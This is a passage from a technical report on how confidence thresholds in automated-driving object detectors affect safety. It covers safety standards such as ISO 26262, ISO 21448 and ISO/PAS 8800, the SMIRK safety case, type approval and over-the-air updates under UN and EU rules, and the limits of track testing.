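The assumed delay is somewhat too short. The longest computing times the researchers measured for the monitor's two parts add up to about 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit by roughly 1 km/h. Waiting for the next lidar scan would lower it further.

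To test the design, the researchers deleted a vehicle from the detector's list in simulation, at eight starting speeds and ten distances. At the three speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as with immediate full braking. Above the limit, there were more collisions than with immediate full braking. When nothing was deleted, brief false alarms caused some extra braking but barely changed the car's speed.

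The guarantee does not cover an obstacle moving towards the car, and the monitor can only brake, not steer. The gap in the proof also applies here, because the simulated car used the complete Depth Clustering program, including the steps that the researchers had not verified.

### Is one detector's threshold a good guide to risk?

Manufacturers can object that testing a single detector at different thresholds reveals little about crash risk, because vehicles can combine several sensors, a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, and the manufacturer tests the complete system. The Intel Labs results support this objection. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the detector's misses from 34 to 542, but the system with the monitor missed four objects at both settings.

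Many misses are also harmless, so a sweep that counts every miss would exaggerate the danger. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes a missed object from a miss that leads to a collision, and argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only in the second case.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines, or fuses, the sensors' results. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 per cent of trucks.

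| Fusion rule | Trucks missed |
|---|---|
| Keep a truck if either sensor finds it, independent misses | 0.01% |
| Keep a truck if either sensor finds it, half of the misses shared | 0.5% |
| Keep a truck only if both sensors find it, independent misses | 2% |

The last rule suppresses false alarms but misses more trucks than either sensor alone. A truck can also be missed if each detector applies its threshold before the scores are combined. If a truck scores 0.38 in both detectors and each discards boxes below 0.40, the fusion software receives neither box, even though both sensors provided some evidence of the truck. Software that combines the scores first could still keep it.

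Fusion can also include checks on how objects behave over time. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) checked whether fused objects behaved as expected, using roadside sensors at a German motorway and a city intersection. A truck that vanished in the middle of the road could fail such a check.

Redundancy does not protect against a fault that all the parts share. Bansal and colleagues point out that running several copies of the same system does not correct an error in the algorithm. Two copies of PointPillars with the same weights and threshold would miss the same truck in the same scan. Bansal and colleagues also list four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the system did not detect a truck, trailer or crash barrier in the vehicle's path. They caution that these failures did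 not necessarily cause the crashes, and the list does not show whether a threshold contributed.

The objection is therefore right that a detector's sweep does not estimate crash risk. But testing the whole system at one value of t does not show how it would perform at another. To show that the threshold hardly matters, a manufacturer would have to repeat the system test at several values, as Buerkle and colleagues did on recorded data.

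### Planners that receive features instead of boxes

Another option is to plan without a thresholded object list. An end-to-end planner is a trained model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. It represents the scene as features, which are numbers the network has learned to compute, and a small change in the sensor data does not necessarily make an object suddenly disappear from them.

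Many of these planners still detect objects. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) names four recent designs that keep detection and mapping components covering hundreds of candidates. The planner in *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) represents each possible object as a query, a set of numbers describing it, and still discards queries whose classification score is below a threshold.

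The remaining queries go to a part of the network that estimates the probability of avoiding each object at each future moment. The planner multiplies these probabilities:

score for avoiding collisions = product of p over all objects and time steps

Suppose a path has a 0.7 probability of avoiding a truck at each of two time steps and is otherwise safe. Its score is the product of these probabilities, 0.49. If the planner discards the truck's query, the truck's probabilities drop out of the product and the score rises to 1, the same as if the car were certain to avoid the truck.

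The truck can still affect the planner's choice of path, because an earlier stage rates each path using features of the complete scene. But the object-by-object check also contributes to safety: adding it raised the benchmark's collision-avoidance score from 99.2 to 99.5 out of 100. With the check, the planner still collided in 61 of 12,146 recorded scenarios, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its safety scores are not formal guarantees. Their main comparisons do not vary the query threshold, so they don't show whether a different value would have prevented any of the 61 collisions.

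*Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies the same weakness in planners that rely on a small set of queries. When such a system misses an object, the planner also loses the information about the risk it poses. The paper adds a second branch that predicts the risk at every location directly from the scene's features. Like the Intel Labs monitor, this branch gives the planner information that doesn't depend on the object list, though here a neural network produces it.

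Some planners have no object list. The planner in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* condenses the scene into 32 tokens, which are small groups of features, and is trained without object or map labels. *Echo Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner, SSR, that uses navigation commands to select the important regions of the scene and is also trained without such labels. These designs have no threshold t for an engineer to set. However, the network still has to fit everything that matters into a small number of features, and it can leave out a truck without producing a low score that a tester could find.

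A planner may also still make a hard choice at the end. Kim and colleagues' planner scores 128 candidate paths and follows the one with the highest score. If the top two are a braking path at 0.61 and a continuing path at 0.60, a drop of 0.02 in the first score makes the car continue instead of brake. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) also scores candidate paths, but notes that planners commonly calculate one path directly. Those planners don't choose between candidates, but a small change in the features could still change the calculated path sharply.

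A correct description of the scene can have no effect on the planner's path, so asking the model for one does not solve the inspection problem. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) examines where facts from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, must enter a planner to affect its path. The paper suggests that developers could use its check of this influence in a safety argument.

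Testers could also remove the truck from a recorded scene and see whether the planned path changes. If the path stays the same and leads into the truck, the planner has ignored the truck. For planners that score candidate paths, the gap between the best path that avoids the truck and the best one that hits it could replace the score margin. A planner that calculates only one path has no such gap to measure, so a tester could see that it avoided the truck but not how close it came to ignoring the truck.

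## What do safety standards ask of a detector's settings?

None of the main automotive safety standards prescribes a confidence threshold. They require the manufacturer to show that the car uses the intended value and that the detector performs well enough with it. Different standards cover these two requirements, so when a detector misses an object, an engineer first has to work out which kind of failure caused it.

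### Three ways to lose the truck

| What happens | Kind of failure | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changes t from 0.5 to 1.0, and the software discards every box that scores below 1 | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 |
| An engineer types 0.8 instead of 0.3 | Development error | ISO 26262 |
| t is 0.5, as specified, and the truck scores 0.45 | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (International Organization for Standardization, 2018), now in its second edition, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. The malfunction can result from a random hardware failure, such as a flipped bit, or a systematic failure, which stems from a mistake in development.

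In the last row of the table, the software discards the box because 0.45 is below 0.5, as its designers intended, so nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 does not cover this kind of problem because it does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers it as a functional insufficiency, which is a hazard source that lies in the specification or in limited performance.

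The same value of t can result from a development error or an insufficient specification. If the specification sets t to 0.3 and the car uses 0.5, that is a development error. If the specification sets t to 0.5 because that value had the best F1, the specification is insufficient. A library update that changes the NMS limit without anyone noticing is also a development error, because the team failed to control the change.

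The remedies also differ. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, recommends storing a safety-related value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and comparing the copies when the software reads them. For larger sets of data, it suggests checksums. These checks would reveal a flipped bit in t, but not a typing error, because both copies would contain the wrong number. A team needs reviews and change control to catch typing errors, and BSI, the British standards body, lists these among the supporting processes in ISO 26262. Neither the storage checks nor these processes would solve the problem of the truck that scores 0.45.

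### Is a threshold calibration data?

ISO 26262 has two categories for values that engineers set outside the program code: calibration data and configuration data. ISO defines calibration data as "data that will be applied as software parameter values after the software build". Examples include an engine's idle speed and a code for left-hand or right-hand steering. Configuration data controls the build itself, for instance by selecting which code variant goes into the finished program.

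A detection threshold fits the definition of calibration data if the program reads it from a file at start-up, as Autoware's programs do. If a developer writes the number into the source code, it is part of the software. Whether to export a detector with or without NMS is closer to configuration data, because it determines which code the exported file contains.

The network's weights also fit the definition of calibration data if the program loads them from a separate file. But nobody can state a useful range for each of several million weights, as an engineer can for t. The definition comes from a standard written for conventional software and does not distinguish the weights from a setting like t.

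Unlike an idle speed of 800 revolutions per minute, which means the same thing in every engine, a threshold of t = 0.4 can have a different effect whenever engineers replace, retrain or convert the network. The record of an approved threshold should therefore identify the exact network file, its number format and the non-maximum suppression (NMS) limit.

The software part of ISO 26262 includes requirements for configurable software. The chip maker Renesas describes one way to handle such software, which is to verify it over a range of allowed values and then show that the customer's values lie within that range.

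For t, this can take little testing, because raising t only removes boxes. On a given set of images, misses are therefore highest at the top of the range and false alarms are highest at the bottom. In the Intel Labs sweep, a supplier who allowed any value from 0.3 to 0.5 could state that the detector produces at most 90 misses and 45 false alarms anywhere in that range.

The shortcut does not work for the NMS limit, because changing that limit can restore the detection of one car and remove the detection of another. It may not work for the complete vehicle either, since extra false boxes at a low t can cause tracking errors.

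A car can have a perfectly controlled threshold and still be unsafe. ZVEI describes full compliance with ISO 26262 as the usual minimum for functional safety, but warns that it is not generally enough to make a product safe.

### Finding the conditions that cause a miss

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, summarise the process in ISO 21448, which was still a draft when they wrote. ISO published the full standard later that year. Developers repeat these steps until the remaining risk is acceptable:

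1. Specify the function and analyse what harm it could cause.
2. Look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness, such as fog or a half-hidden pedestrian.
3. If the system's response is unacceptable, modify the function and update the requirements.
4. Test the system in the hazardous scenarios already known.
5. Search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and add any that turn up to the known ones.

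Suppose developers find during a test drive that the detector scores overturned trucks at 0.45. Lowering the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.4 or adding a monitor would be a functional modification. After either change, the developers would have to return to the first step, because the change could create a new hazard. A lower threshold, for example, can cause unnecessary braking.

The last two steps treat known and unknown misses differently. A sweep on recorded data can find objects that the detector still detects at the chosen t, but only by a small margin. Scenes with such objects are good places to start looking for unknown hazards, because a little rain or glare may be enough to make the detector miss the objects.

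### What the newer texts add for AI

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 contain little about training data or about networks that developers retrain. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses both subjects. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before a full standard is ready. It covers all three kinds of failure in the table above (output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors) when they arise in an AI component.

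ISO devotes separate chapters to four matters that bear on a detector's settings:

- Data: how to analyse, specify, verify and maintain the sets used for training and testing.
- Targets: how to derive safety requirements for the AI component, and what role numerical targets play beside other arguments.
- Testing: how to verify the component, then the system that contains it.
- Operation: how to collect data from the road, and how to handle retraining, renewed validation and renewed approval.

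The chapter on requirements has a subsection on "metrics, measurements and threshold design". In safety work, "threshold" often means the pass mark for a metric, such as a maximum miss rate of 7 per cent, so the heading does not show that there is a rule about t.

According to the paper *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the requirements partly from weaknesses that appear in operation, so the requirements can change after the car is on sale. A second paper, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), counts checks on data coverage and monitoring during driving among the activities in the specification.

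*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's charge, along with the AI system that contains it, and applies ISO 26262 to everything else. A detector's score filter could fall under either standard, because it is an ordinary comparison in conventional code but its effect depends entirely on the detector's network. If one group of engineers handled the network and another handled the filter, each group could complete its own checks without testing the two together.

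ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, it registered two parts of a full standard as new projects. One is a vocabulary, and the other, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, will contain general requirements for every kind of AI. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. A report on metrics is also in preparation, with a start date of June 2026, according to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

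Two other documents cover the whole automated vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for a detector. The manufacturer chooses and justifies the targets, and updates the argument when the vehicle changes. An engineer who changed t would therefore have to revisit every claim that depends on the old value.

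### Where does the miss target come from?

A safety case for a detector must state acceptable error rates, which the standards leave to the manufacturer to set. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not happened for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request.

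Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* reports that a detection rate above 99 per cent is usually expected and that neural networks did not meet it. The article recommends restricting the claim to cases where the network is good enough, such as people between 3 and 50 metres away who are less than half hidden. It also recommends that developers define, as part of the evaluation, how confident the network must be before the software accepts a detection, which makes the choice of this threshold, t, part of the safety evidence.

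Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, suggest that future standards set minimum values for recall, precision and box accuracy at each distance, with the most weight on recall. Such targets can easily go wrong, as their own example shows. They treat an AP of 90.2 per cent as the chance of finding a pedestrian in one frame, but AP does not give the chance of a detection at any one threshold. They then calculate that requiring two hits in three frames would raise the chance to 97.3 per cent, which assumes that the frames are independent.

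### A safety argument at t = 0.5

The following argument covers an invented pedestrian detector in a car that drives at up to 50 km/h. The figures are illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to justify each one.

1. Hazard: the car hits a pedestrian because it does not brake.
2. Vehicle target: when a pedestrian is in the car's path, the software confirms the pedestrian in time to stop in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters.
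3. Detector target: the tracker needs three hits in five frames. If frames were independent, the detector could miss a pedestrian in up to 4.7 per cent of frames, so the team sets a limit of 4 per cent.
4. Detector evidence: on images kept out of training, the detector misses 3 per cent of pedestrians at t = 0.5.
5. System evidence: the software confirms the pedestrian in time in about 3,000 independent recorded encounters, without a failure. This supports the vehicle target with 95 per cent confidence, and does not rely on the assumption in step 3.
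6. Transfer: the cars on the road use the tested settings, and pedestrians there score about as high as those in the tests.

A complete safety case would need a second branch for unnecessary braking.

Suppose two detectors both pass the first five steps, and the team measures their miss rates above and below the chosen threshold.

| t | Misses, detector A | Misses, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 1% |
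| 0.5 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.3% | 12% |

Step 6 fails for detector B. The evidence in steps 4 and 5 is still valid, because it concerns t = 0.5 and nobody has changed t. But if every pedestrian's score fell by 0.1, the detector would miss as many pedestrians as if t were raised to 0.6. Detector B would then miss 12 per cent of pedestrians in single frames, three times its limit. Even if misses were independent between frames, the tracker would fail to confirm about 14 pedestrians in 1,000, while the vehicle target allows one. With the same drop in scores, detector A would stay within its limit.

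Detector B misses far fewer people at 0.4, so an assessor would also ask why the team did not choose that setting. The reason is presumably that false alarms rise. If they rise steeply, a new kind of roadside object that scores slightly higher than the ones in the test could cause the car to brake for no reason.

### Is the sensitivity harmless if nobody touches t?

A manufacturer could reply that results at t = 0.6, or any other value, are irrelevant because the car will always run at 0.5, which the team has tested, locked and protected with a checksum. This argument has some merit, since every cutoff has objects on either side of it and a steep curve is not a defect in itself. If the only danger were a wrong setting, the controls in ISO 26262 would deal with it.

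Locking the threshold t does not help if the detector's scores change while t stays the same, as happened in the tests at night and after conversion to 8 bits.

A team can decide whether its own detector's setting is acceptable by comparing how far scores can fall before the detector exceeds its miss limit with how far they are expected to fall on the road. If detector B's miss rate reaches the 4 per cent limit at t = 0.52, its scores can fall by only 0.02. The setting is acceptable if rain, darkness, glare and the car's own chip hardly change the scores, but a fall of 0.05 would invalidate the safety argument. The team would then have to lower t, retrain the network, add a monitor or keep the car off the road in those conditions.

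The comparison is only a first check, because fog does not lower every score by the same amount. Detector A's flat curve can also be misleading, because few pedestrians in its test data score between 0.5 and 0.6, but dense fog might lower many pedestrians' scores from 0.9 to 0.4. The only way to find out is to test the detector in fog.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Complete safety cases for learned detectors are seldom public. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The researchers still published the full safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 items of evidence for a machine-learning component.

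SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 network then checks whether the camera image contains a pedestrian at that position. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few simple rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

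The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Unnecessary braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it, which helps explain why the limit on false alarms is much tighter than the limit on misses. The table shows results on the final test data, which engineers from a separate company used to check the network.

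| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

For the last limit, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the team tested against 3 per cent. The complete system had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so it passed the test without meeting the written requirement.

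Borg and colleagues used 27,843 validation images to choose a threshold of t = 0.448, which was meant to keep false alarms within the limit of 0.1 per 100 images with a safety margin. At that threshold, the network produced 0.42 false alarms per 100 images on the first set of test images, more than four times the limit. On the final test data, its false-alarm rate was about twice the limit.

The probable reason is that the development images contained only one kind of non-pedestrian object, a cylinder, while the test images contained cones and spheres, and later cubes and pyramids. Some of the false alarms were also real children whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the annotated ones, so braking for them would have been right. But a threshold that met its target on one set of images missed it on two others, even in a simulator with perfect weather. In the invented argument above,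 the equivalent failure would appear at step 4.

The anomaly detector brought false alarms within the limit but also rejected some pedestrians, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to more than 2,900, out of 92,592. The anomaly detector also has its own cutoff, and the team switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were unreliable. SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, so a single wrong rejection can make SMIRK keep missing a pedestrian.

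In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. It still hit the pedestrian in the two scenarios where they started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. It never braked for the simple shapes. The team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent in speeds, distances and other values, and SMIRK passed again.

Borg and colleagues did not vary t in those tests. They plot precision and recall over the full range of thresholds but check the requirements only at 0.448. None of the requirements limits how quickly the results may change around that value, so a detector whose results change as steeply as detector B's could satisfy them all.

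## What do regulators approve, and what happens when a setting changes later?

In most large car markets, an authority approves a vehicle or its driving system before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neither process includes a separate approval of a detector's confidence threshold t. How the manufacturer classifies a later change to t largely determines whether an authority hears about it.

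### Approval before sale, or the manufacturer's own certificate

Type approval is permission to sell a vehicle type after an authority has checked it against regulations. The authority, or a test organisation working for it, examines documents and sample vehicles and issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then build any number of vehicles to the same design.

The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries base their approvals on UN regulations made under a 1958 agreement. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the agreement has 62 parties and that a self-driving vehicle produced in one of them can be sold in the others without further checks. If the authority that first approves a vehicle misses a weakness in its detector, the others will probably not check for it.

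No US authority approves a car model before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars afterwards and order recalls. A manufacturer may not sell a car it cannot certify, as NHTSA points out in a notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*.

A car can meet every federal standard and still be recalled for a safety defect. No federal standard tests detectors directly, so a robotaxi's perception software usually comes to NHTSA's attention through crash reports and defect investigations, after the vehicle is on the road.

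### The rules at the end of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In two votes, it adopted the same technical content as UN Regulation No. 185, which belongs to the 1958 agreement and leads to type approvals, and as a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement. The 1998 agreement includes the United States, China and Canada but does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

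Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the end of 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take 13 objections. Otherwise, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The new rules contain few fixed tests. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding, assessing and controlling risks. Assessors also run confirmatory tests to check whether the vehicle behaves as the safety case claims. An explanatory note on GlobalAutoRegs allows assessors to choose the test scenarios from those claims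 and to run them in simulation.

The EU has had its own rules since 2022. They originally covered vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route or while parking, and the current consolidated text dates from March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists "false/missed detection" as an example of a functional insufficiency, so missing a truck because it scores 0.45 at t = 0.5 clearly falls within the regulation. However, the risk is considered unreasonable if the vehicle's overall risk is higher than that of a comparable vehicle with a human driver, which cannot be determined from a single missed truck.

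An applicant in the EU must describe how well the system detects and responds to objects, outline its software architecture, and summarise how it validated the system. The application form has no entry for a confidence threshold. The authority also runs its own tests, for which the European Commission (2025) has published guidance.

The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but the vote does not make it US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each party is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that concludes it cannot do so sends the UN forum a written explanation. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN working group. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the paper's possible chapters, which include a safety management system and a safety case, neither of which was a federal requirement by the end of 2026.

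Other US proposals adapt existing standards to cars without a steering wheel or pedals. The Brake Report describes a proposal to adapt the brake standard, FMVSS 135, without changing the required stopping distances. A stopping-distance test measures how quickly a car stops once the brakes are applied, regardless of what the detector has detected.

China is adding more detailed requirements to the global text. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they will cover Level 3 systems and also Level 4, in which nobody has to be ready to take over. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft includes standardised test scenarios and was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026.

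| Rules | Tests of the vehicle | Audit of safety case and management system | Examination of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Yes, to confirm the safety case | Yes | Only as part of the safety case |
| EU rules of 2022 | Yes | Yes | Only through documents and vehicle tests |
| US federal standards | Yes, for functions such as braking | No | No |
| China's draft standard | Yes, with standardised scenarios | Yes, following the global text | No separate check announced |

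The UK applies UN regulations, so its approvals should resemble the first row once Regulation 185 is in force. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must also authorise a car, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives, before the car may legally drive itself.

### Lowering t from 0.5 to 0.4 by an over-the-air update

Suppose a manufacturer has type approval for a driverless shuttle whose detector runs at t = 0.5, and now wants to lower t to 0.4 with an over-the-air update (new software sent through the mobile network). The weights stay the same, so the update can only add boxes. The detector cannot miss more objects than before, but it may produce more false alarms.

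UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates in countries that apply it. A change to a configuration parameter counts as an update, so the manufacturer must follow the procedure even if it only edits a number in a file. The software company itemis notes that this applies whether the new value is sent over the air or loaded by cable in a workshop.

The manufacturer must have a software update management system, a set of procedures for planning, checking and recording updates. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The change to t would go through roughly the following steps.

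1. The manufacturer records the old and new software versions and the vehicles that will receive the update.
2. It assesses whether the update affects any type approval. This includes checking whether the documents behind the approval still describe the vehicle and whether the test results still apply to it.
3. If the approval is affected, the manufacturer contacts the authority that granted it. The authority decides whether to extend the approval and which tests to repeat.
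4. If the authority extends the approval or issues a new one, the software gets a new identification number.
5. The manufacturer tells the vehicles' users about the update and installs it. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

The number in step 4 is called an RXSWIN, short for "RX software identification number", where X stands for the UN regulation concerned. For steering software approved under Regulation 79, the testing company UL Solutions suggests using RX79 followed by the manufacturer's own code for the software version. The EU's rules for automated vehicles have a similar identifier, the R2022/1426SWIN.

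An inspector can read the RXSWIN from a vehicle, but it does not reveal the value of t. It identifies an entry in the manufacturer's records, which must show the corresponding software versions. The RXSWIN is tied to the approval, so it does not have to change with every edit. If the manufacturer decides in step 2 that lowering t from 0.5 to 0.4 does not affect the approval, the shuttle can keep the same RXSWIN.

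Later amendments to Regulation 156 apply these numbers to more systems. An interpretation paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* concludes that updating registered vehicles requires an RXSWIN for every type approval assessed during the process, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. The wider use of these numbers doesn't settle whether a new threshold needs an extension of the type approval.

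Much therefore depends on step 2, where a manufacturer could argue either way. It might call the change routine tuning because the sensors, the network and the driving functions are the same, and the approval documents may never have mentioned t. But if the safety case contains error rates measured at t = 0.5, those rates no longer describe the vehicle. A change that can affect when a driverless shuttle brakes should go to the authority, and a cautious manufacturer would probably submit it.

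The EU's framework law on type approval, Regulation 2018/858, requires the manufacturer to report any change to the particulars in its approval documents without delay. The authority can then issue a revision, which updates the documents, or an extension, which it uses if inspections or tests have to be repeated, or it can require a new approval. A manufacturer that wrote "t = 0.5" into its documents would have to report the update, while one that described the detector in general terms might conclude that the update didn't change anything in its documents.

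None of these rules lists the tests to repeat when a threshold changes. Since the detector cannot miss more objects at 0.4 than at 0.5, the team could sensibly start by testing for false alarms from harmless roadside objects, spray, bridges and anything that scored just under 0.5 in earlier recordings. The team would also need to rerun the tracker and planner with the extra boxes. If the manufacturer instead raised t from 0.4 to 0.5, the paperwork would be the same, but the detector could miss a truck that it detected before the update.

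In the United States, the manufacturer would not need permission for the update, because there is no approval to extend. Its reporting duties depend on the reason for the change. If engineers lowered t to make the ride smoother or to find distant cars earlier, the manufacturer may have nothing to report. If they lowered it because the cars were missing trucks, and this amounts to a safety defect, the update is the remedy in a recall. The manufacturer must then inform NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists, and must also notify the owners. Waymo and Zoox both recalled software after their crashes.

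In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists Regulation 156 among the rules the agency handles, so the procedure begins with the same assessment. China has been stricter. In 2021, its industry ministry told manufacturers not to add or update automated driving functions online without approval. Sending a new threshold to a driverless car plausibly counts as such an update, and would then need the ministry's approval.

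### One rule that tests both errors

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, applies to ordinary cars with a driver. It tests for missed and unnecessary braking but does not mention a detector or its settings.

The standard requires cars to brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The track tests use lower speeds, up to about 62 mph for a vehicle ahead (Jacob, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*), and the car must avoid any contact.

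Two more tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds braking of 0.25 g or more, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

A manufacturer therefore cannot pass with a system that brakes for everything, or with one that brakes so rarely that it never brakes without cause. If the car's detector has a confidence threshold, lowering it makes the contact tests easier to pass and the false-activation tests harder.

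But the two false-activation tests in FMVSS 127 cover very few of the harmless scenes that drivers meet. Truck drivers have told regulators that emergency braking systems reacted to the shadow of a bridge or to guardrails on a bend. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle in the road. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks, but a car could pass both tests and still brake for a shadow.

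NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, with a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. Amendments that followed industry petitions took effect in January 2025. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed delaying the deadlines to September 2031 and September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces this proposal and a 60-day comment period, although its title suggests a final decision. The original deadlines were still law at the end of 2026.

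NHTSA attributes the delay to preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers it causes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

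### Could track tests find one lost truck?

A fixed set of track tests would almost certainly not reveal that a detector had stopped detecting one truck among thousands of objects. In the Intel Labs data, the detector stopped detecting 56 of 3,046 objects when t was raised from 0.3 to 0.5. The table gives the chance that at least one test run would include one of those 56 if a tester could show the car a different object in each run, drawn at random from the 3,046.

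| Objects lost | 20 runs | 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 3,046 | 31% | 84% | 162 |
| 1 of 3,046 | 0.7% | 3% | About 9,100 |

Real track tests would do worse than this because they use standard targets, such as a soft replica of a car, on a clear track, rather than objects drawn at random. If the detector gives the replica a score of 0.95, it will detect the replica at both t = 0.4 and t = 0.5, and a hundred repetitions would reveal no difference between the two settings.

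A run can also end well even if the detector misses the target for a while, because the score usually rises as the car approaches and the car may still stop in time. The tester then learns little about how close the detector came to failing.

Track tests are useful for other reasons. They show whether the sensors, software and brakes of a real vehicle work together, and they can expose a gross error, such as a threshold of 0.9 entered by mistake. Their results are also hard to dispute, because they depend only on whether the car touches the target.

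Confirmatory tests under the UN rules could reveal more if assessors chose scenes with scores close to the detection threshold. An assessor with a list of the smallest score margins could pick the scene in which a truck scored 0.42 against a threshold of t = 0.4, and replay it in simulation with slightly different light or a slightly different angle. The assessor would learn more about the threshold from one such test than from many runs at a soft target car. But the assessor would have to know that the list exists, and the published summaries of the UN rules mention no requirement for manufacturers to make one.

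### Why regulators rely on audits and reports from the road

The Commission argues that automated driving systems are so complex that tests and performance requirements need support from the manufacturer's own evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. Its regulation therefore sets criteria for approval authorities or their technical services to assess how the manufacturer manages safety, whether its safety concept covers the relevant scenarios, and whether its simulations are credible. The UN rules follow the same reasoning. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes audited management systems, strict criteria for virtual tests, and continuous monitoring after vehicles go on sale.

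The numbers in the table support their position. No authority can run 9,100 track tests with different objects for each new version of the software, but a manufacturer can replay millions of recorded frames overnight. An auditor can then ask how the team chose t, what happens when it is 0.05 higher or lower, and who may change it, questions that take little effort to answer and bear directly on the risk.

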